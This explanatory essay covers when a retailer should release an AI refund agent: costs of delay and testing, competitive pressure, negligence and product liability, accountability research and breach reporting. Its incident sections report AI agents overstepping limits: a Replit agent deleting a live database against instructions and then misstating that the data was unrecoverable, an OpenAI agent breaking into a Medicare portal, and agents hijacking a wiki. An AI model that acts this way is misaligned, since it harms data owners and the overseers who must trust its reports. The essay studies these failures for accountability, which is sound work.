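Critics of drug regulation have long argued that patients also die when a regulator delays a good drug. Nobody connects those deaths to the delay, whereas journalists can find the victims of a harmful drug that was approved. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls the unnoticed deaths an "invisible graveyard". It is an advocate's essay, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser make much the same case in an academic journal. They think the FDA gives too much weight to harm it causes and too little to harm it fails to prevent, partly because it wants to avoid blame. The cancer drug oxaliplatin won US approval in 2002, after at least 29 other countries had approved it.

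Delay can also discourage the development of new drugs. The Mercatus Center, a policy institute that favours faster review, cites an association between each three-month delay and one fewer drug in development for the same disease.

A single standard of proof can be too strict for one disease and too lax for another, so the case against delay is strong only for some patients. Regulators normally allow an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the threshold that would minimise the expected harm to patients from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. It was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but 1.2% for prostate cancer, for which the usual standard was too permissive.

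Defenders of regulation have good replies. CEI's *Deadly Overcaution*, which attacks the FDA, acknowledges that they always cite thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in over 40 countries before anyone established that it caused severe birth defects. The American delay has also shrunk. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that the typical review time for standard drugs fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 months in 2003, and cite research that found no clear lag behind other countries by 2012. They also cite a study in which drugs with long reviews had fewer adverse reactions. Slow review may have made those drugs safer, although the drugs may have differed in other ways.

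Delay could also harm the retailer's customers. If an audit found that staff disclose data in 2 of every 10,000 requests, as in the earlier example, they would make 36 disclosures in 90 days, compared with 1.8 for a good agent. Each day the retailer holds back a good agent would then lead to about 0.4 more disclosures of customer data.

Counting the disclosures that staff would otherwise make adds £1 to the value of each request. Immediate release then gains about £173,000, which is much better than refusing. Testing first gains £257,000 if the test takes no time. If the agent will be replaced after 90 days, the retailer can't make up days lost to testing, so a test that delays release by more than about four weeks is worse than immediate release. The cost of delay therefore justifies skipping the test only if the test is slow. These results depend on what the audit shows about staff disclosures.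 If staff almost never disclose data, customers lose very little while they wait.

A dying patient who takes an unproven drug bears the risk but also gets any benefit. Releasing the refund agent early can put people at risk who gain nothing from it, such as a neighbour whose order number somebody else types in.

### Competitors as a reason to ship

Competitive pressure can be a serious argument for release. If a rival releases its refund agent first, the retailer may lose customers permanently, along with the real conversations that would help it improve its own agent. If the rival's agent is worse, holding back could increase total disclosures, because the customers who leave would be using the worse agent.

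These are costs of delay, so the retailer can estimate them and include them in the calculation. Suppose the 3,000-case test takes two weeks and staff never disclose data. Testing first is then worth about £96,000, which is £103,000 more than immediate release. Skipping the test would be justified only if launching two weeks earlier were worth more than £103,000, or about £7,400 a day, which is nearly four times the agent's daily savings at full volume. A manager who believes an earlier launch is worth that much should write the figure down and explain where it came from.

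The firm also gets a head start only if its rival waits. If both skip their tests to be first, neither gains an advantage and both may release a bad agent. Each can cite the other as its reason for skipping tests, as AI developers can. An agreement on minimum tests, or a regulator that requires them, would remove much of this pressure, but a retailer can't arrange either by itself.

A competitor's actions don't change how often the refund agent discloses data. Competition can make a quicker test or an earlier capped release worthwhile, but it can't remove any of the bars on full acceptance. If the retailer can't wait two weeks, it can start with 100 requests a day while the test runs. It would then have an agent in use almost as soon as its rival, with a twentieth as many customers' requests at risk each day as in a full release.

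## Who answers when an accepted risk becomes an incident

Suppose the operations director signs the acceptance, and in the second week the refund agent sends one customer's new address to another customer. People will ask who is accountable, which could mean who explains why the retailer let the agent act, who repairs the harm, who pays for it, or whom a court or regulator punishes. The director's signature settles only who explains. Technical staff will do most of the repair, the company or its insurer will usually pay, and the law determines whether anyone is punished.

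### Three incidents

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, so the airline refused to pay. It in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called "a remarkable submission" in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

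Moffatt got the money but little explanation, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a retailer would struggle to argue that its refund agent, which can pay out money, is more independent of the company than a chatbot that only answered questions.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a coding company. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent then produced a message saying that it had "panicked" and that Lemkin could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, offered a refund and promised an investigation. The company also began separating test databases from live ones.

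Replit therefore paid something and made a repeat less likely, but the customer did the most urgent repair. The agent's confession was weak evidence of why it made the mistake, because a language model can produce a plausible but false account of its own errors. This agent had also just been wrong about whether the data was recoverable.

The third incident affected a government. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released to parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed.

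OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. It notified the government on 10 September by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email was sent and 92 days after the break-in itself. Up to 54 of those 92 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 more before it notified anyone.

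OpenAI apologised on 29 September and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into AI. At the October hearings, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports.

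The public explanation is still incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, but Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. The email is the more direct source, but it is also the company's account of its own incident. The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations but has not published the findings.

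Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the break-in. An earlier audit, described by Information Age, had found Services Australia's arrangements for handling security incidents only "partly effective".

Services Australia, the victim, did much of the repair. Its staff confirmed the flaw and secured the portal, and the responsible minister asked for the data to move to a better-protected platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. There is no public sign that OpenAI paid for any of this.

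OpenAI also looks unlikely to be punished. In September, Albanese said the inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026)). By November, the Guardian was reporting that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to the aggregator Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The lack of an investigation doesn't establish that OpenAI broke no law. When reporters asked Albanese whether that was why it had avoided charges, he did not answer directly.

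### What a signed record does in court

A customer who sues the retailer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care to avoid a harm it should have foreseen. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. English courts weigh similar factors without using a formula.

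The £30,000 filter on outgoing replies would cost the retailer more than it saved, but a court deciding negligence looks at the harm to the customer. The filter would prevent about 3.65 disclosures a year, so leaving it out is negligent under Hand's test if that harm averages more than about £8,200 per disclosure.

A signed acceptance can help the retailer if it shows that the director considered the customers' losses, paid for sensible tests and limited the release. It can also help the customer if it shows that the director knew about a danger and went ahead. If the director signs the draft without the cheap trials of shared accounts, and a shared account causes the disclosure, the customer's lawyer can show that the retailer foresaw the problem and chose not to test for it. Leaving the gap in testing out of the record would not be a reliable defence, because the court can ask what a reasonable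 retailer would have foreseen.

A dated record can also protect a careful director from hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people to judge whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who knew that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take precautions. A record can't remove this bias, but it gives the court evidence of how the risk looked at the time.

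### The Ford Pinto

Lawyers who warn companies against writing down such decisions often cite the Ford Pinto. In 1972, a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto's fuel caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that amount in *Grimshaw v Ford Motor Co.* (1981). The court wrote that Ford had put off cheap corrections, "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

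Many people associate the case with a 1973 Ford memo that compared the cost of preventing fires with the benefit. It priced 180 deaths at $200,000 each and added injuries and burned vehicles, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. Changing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would have cost about $137 million.

Gary Schwartz (1991), in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, showed that Ford actually wrote this memo for federal regulators, about fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. It covered a year's sales by the whole US industry and used the regulators' own figure for the value of a life. The trial judge in *Grimshaw* kept the memo from the jury, but the jurors saw evidence that Ford's own crash tests had exposed the weakness and that improvements would have been cheap. Ford was hurt in court by this evidence that it knew of a danger and could have fixed it, and any company that tests its products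 can't avoid creating evidence of this kind.

The same knowledge did not lead to a criminal conviction. In 1980, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers in another Pinto.

### How jurors treat a firm that did the sums

In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether the analysis itself makes jurors angrier. Almost 500 jury-eligible adults each read one version of a case about a car whose faulty electrical system had caused fatal burns. The company had not adopted a safer design, which would have cost about $4 million for each life saved. In one version, the company had not analyzed costs and risks. In others it had, and the value it placed on a life ranged from about $800,000, roughly what courts awarded, to $3 million, the figure the US traffic-safety regulator used.

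The participants treated the company more harshly when it had done an analysis. They also tended to award more when it had used the higher value of life, even though a company that uses a higher value will pay for more safety improvements. Viscusi's explanation is that the value of life acted as an anchor, and people who wanted to send the company a message picked a sum above it.

The participants decided from written summaries, without hearing lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. The experiment also reappeared in a 2002 book whose research Exxon had partly funded. In a 2008 case about the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the US Supreme Court declined to rely on that body of research because of the funding. The result may still be right, but the funding is a reason to want independent replications before advising every company to stop calculating.

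The danger to the retailer depends on what it writes in the risk acceptance. English courts rarely award punitive damages, but one ground for them is that the defendant expected to profit by more than it would have to pay in compensation. Earlier calculations showed that the refund agent can break even with 20 times the target rate of disclosures. An acceptance that gave this as the reason for release would look very bad in court. One that kept the target as a separate requirement and counted the customers' losses would be easier to defend and a better basis for the decision.

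### Liability without fault

A retailer or vendor can sometimes be liable even if it was careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A company therefore can't excuse a defect by showing that a careful official accepted the risk.

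The directive also makes it riskier to withhold evidence. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose them, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to disprove this. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

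The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't create liability for a privacy infringement or a purely financial loss. A customer whose address leaks would therefore usually have to rely on data-protection law, which allows compensation for distress. Under UK data-protection law, the regulator can also fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches.

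Responsibility can also move from the vendor to its customer. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. A retailer that alters a vendor's refund agent and sells it to other shops would need legal advice on whether its changes count as substantial modifications.

### The incentive to write nothing down

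A company that expects its own documents to be used against it has a reason to keep fewer of them and to keep quiet about incidents that nobody outside has noticed. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site months before other agents attacked Hugging Face in a similar way. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so, but that denial does not cover other executives. The company also said that such incidents needed more transparency, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

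The claim about pressure rests on anonymous testimony. Whether or not that testimony is accurate, other organisations could not prepare for this kind of failure while OpenAI kept it private.

Viscusi later proposed a legal safe harbour for companies that value lives as highly in their safety decisions as government agencies do. Such a company would still compensate people it injured, but would have some protection from punishment for having done the analysis. A court would still need to check the other inputs, because a company could use the government's value of life and still make an unsafe product look safe by underestimating the probability of an accident.

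Other proposals would protect those who report incidents. Recommendation 4 of the Australian review asks the government to explore protections for AI developers and others who promptly report incidents and near misses. As Bot Mutiny quotes it, these might be "analogous to existing Limited Use protections", which restrict how officials can use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. US aviation has long had a similar arrangement. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

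A law can also make records useful to the defence. The Australian government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose AI models cause harm that the companies did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, which is similar, a company whose staff pay bribes has a defence if it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent them, which would be very hard without records. But the Australian proposal is at an early stage, and Edison notes that the government has not defined how much a company must have known or how negligent it must have been.

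The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". That is a good reason not to rely on fines alone. But if executives could go to prison because of a frank document, they would have an even stronger reason not to write one. The law would need to punish them for failing to look for risks or act on them, and give them credit for keeping honest records of what they found and did.

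The retailer can't change the law, but it can require a completed risk acceptance before the payment system gives the agent access, so a manager who doesn't write one can't release the agent. The retailer could also send every sensitive document through its lawyers, hoping that legal privilege will keep the documents out of court. Privilege might protect real legal advice, but this approach could also hide the risks from the engineers and reviewers who need to know about them.

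### What answering for a decision does to judgement

Having to answer for a decision makes people more careful under some conditions but not others, according to *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of the experiments. People think hardest, and question themselves most, when they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how the decision was made.

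People tend to adopt their audience's opinion when they know it, and those who learn that they must justify a decision only after making it mostly look for arguments to defend themselves. A director who receives a risk acceptance form on the eve of a launch that the chief executive has already announced faces both problems. The retailer would do better to name the director when the project starts, and to have someone who has not expressed a view ask the director for reasons.

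Thinking harder doesn't always improve the decision. In one series of experiments covered by the review, people who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details. A director who feels obliged to consider every page of a long safety case might make the same mistake.

Lerner and Tetlock also compared people who had to answer for how they reached a decision with people who had to answer for its outcome. Those who answered for outcomes were more likely to keep investing in a failing choice, perhaps because admitting failure would confirm that they had been wrong. This seems relevant to pilot projects that managers keep extending.

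Later tests complicate the case for judging people only on process. Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability improved judgements when each clue simply added to or subtracted from the answer. It gave no such advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another. The clues to refund fraud may often depend on each other in this way, since a new address and an expensive order may each be harmless alone but suspicious together.

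Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. Answering for process led people to share more useful knowledge, and answering for both kept some of each advantage.

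A manager who approves refunds, like a forecaster in a tournament, gets many results to learn from, so the retailer can judge that manager partly on the measured rate of wrong refunds. One disclosure, or a month without any, is much weaker evidence of the director's judgement. The retailer should judge the director's decision mainly on its reasoning, and track the accuracy of the director's estimates over many releases.

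### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on a person who had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, who suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected.

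The legal outcome after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg fits the argument fairly well. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Vasquez had been distracted, so there was reason to blame her, but Uber had decided how to staff and supervise the car.

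A customer-service worker who reads 100 transcripts a day and misses a disclosure on the 73rd could become the refund agent's crumple zone. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* quotes Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, who warns that employees given a long queue and little explanation will "just click through" and then absorb the blame. She thinks accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". In the same article, Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make suggests that a 99% approval rate probably means reviewers are rubber-stamping. But an excellent agent might deserve 99% approval. Planting wrong suggestions, as the retailer would do in its staged release, gives better evidence of whether the check works.

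A named accepting official can prevent this kind of scapegoating or become another scapegoat. The director in the draft can refuse to sign, lower the payment limit, pay for more tests and switch the agent off. Somebody who signs because the chief executive has already decided can do none of these. Before relying on a signature, an auditor can ask what the signatory could have changed and whether refusing would have stopped the release.

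### Reviewing and reporting the incident

After the refund agent discloses an address, the retailer should compare what happened with the risk the director accepted. The reviewer should work from the signed version of the risk acceptance, because people's memories of what they knew will have changed.

| In the acceptance | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| The approved configuration | The model version, instructions and permissions in use at the time |
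| The estimated failure rate | All the failures found, and the share of conversations that staff really read |
| The list of unexamined situations | The situation in which the failure happened |
| The safeguards | What each one did, and whether anyone had switched it off |
| Any dissent and the reply to it | The actual cause of the failure |
| The stopping rule | The time between the first warning and the agent's shutdown |

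The draft acceptance allowed for a disclosure rate of up to 6 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one disclosure in 3,000 requests is 83%, so the incident by itself doesn't show that the director misjudged the risk. If the agent leaked through a shared account that nobody had tested, the director is at fault for skipping an easy test, and would be even if the month had passed without a leak. If someone widened the agent's access without approval, the director never accepted the risk that caused the harm.

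Under UK and EU data-protection law, the retailer must also report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, as it would be for someone hiding from a violent former partner, the retailer must tell the affected customer without undue delay. It must keep a record of even those breaches that are too minor to report. If staff discover the disclosure on a Friday evening, the deadline is Monday evening, so the retailer needs someone who can decide over the weekend whether to report it.

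Developers of the most advanced models face separate rules. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for initial reports to the authorities, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the act's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that exposed only file names and health statistics might not qualify.

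Australia plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 that would require developers to notify the government rapidly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that fail to do so. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline that began when OpenAI recorded the incident would have saved at least 26 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, which depended on OpenAI's monitoring, or the nine days the government took to pass the news upwards.

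The retailer's contract with its vendor should therefore cover incidents that the vendor discovers later. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, so such notices are no longer unusual. The contract should set a deadline for notice, require the vendor to preserve the agent's logs and name the person who will receive the notice. The retailer should also send a test message to that contact outside office hours and measure how long somebody takes to act on it.
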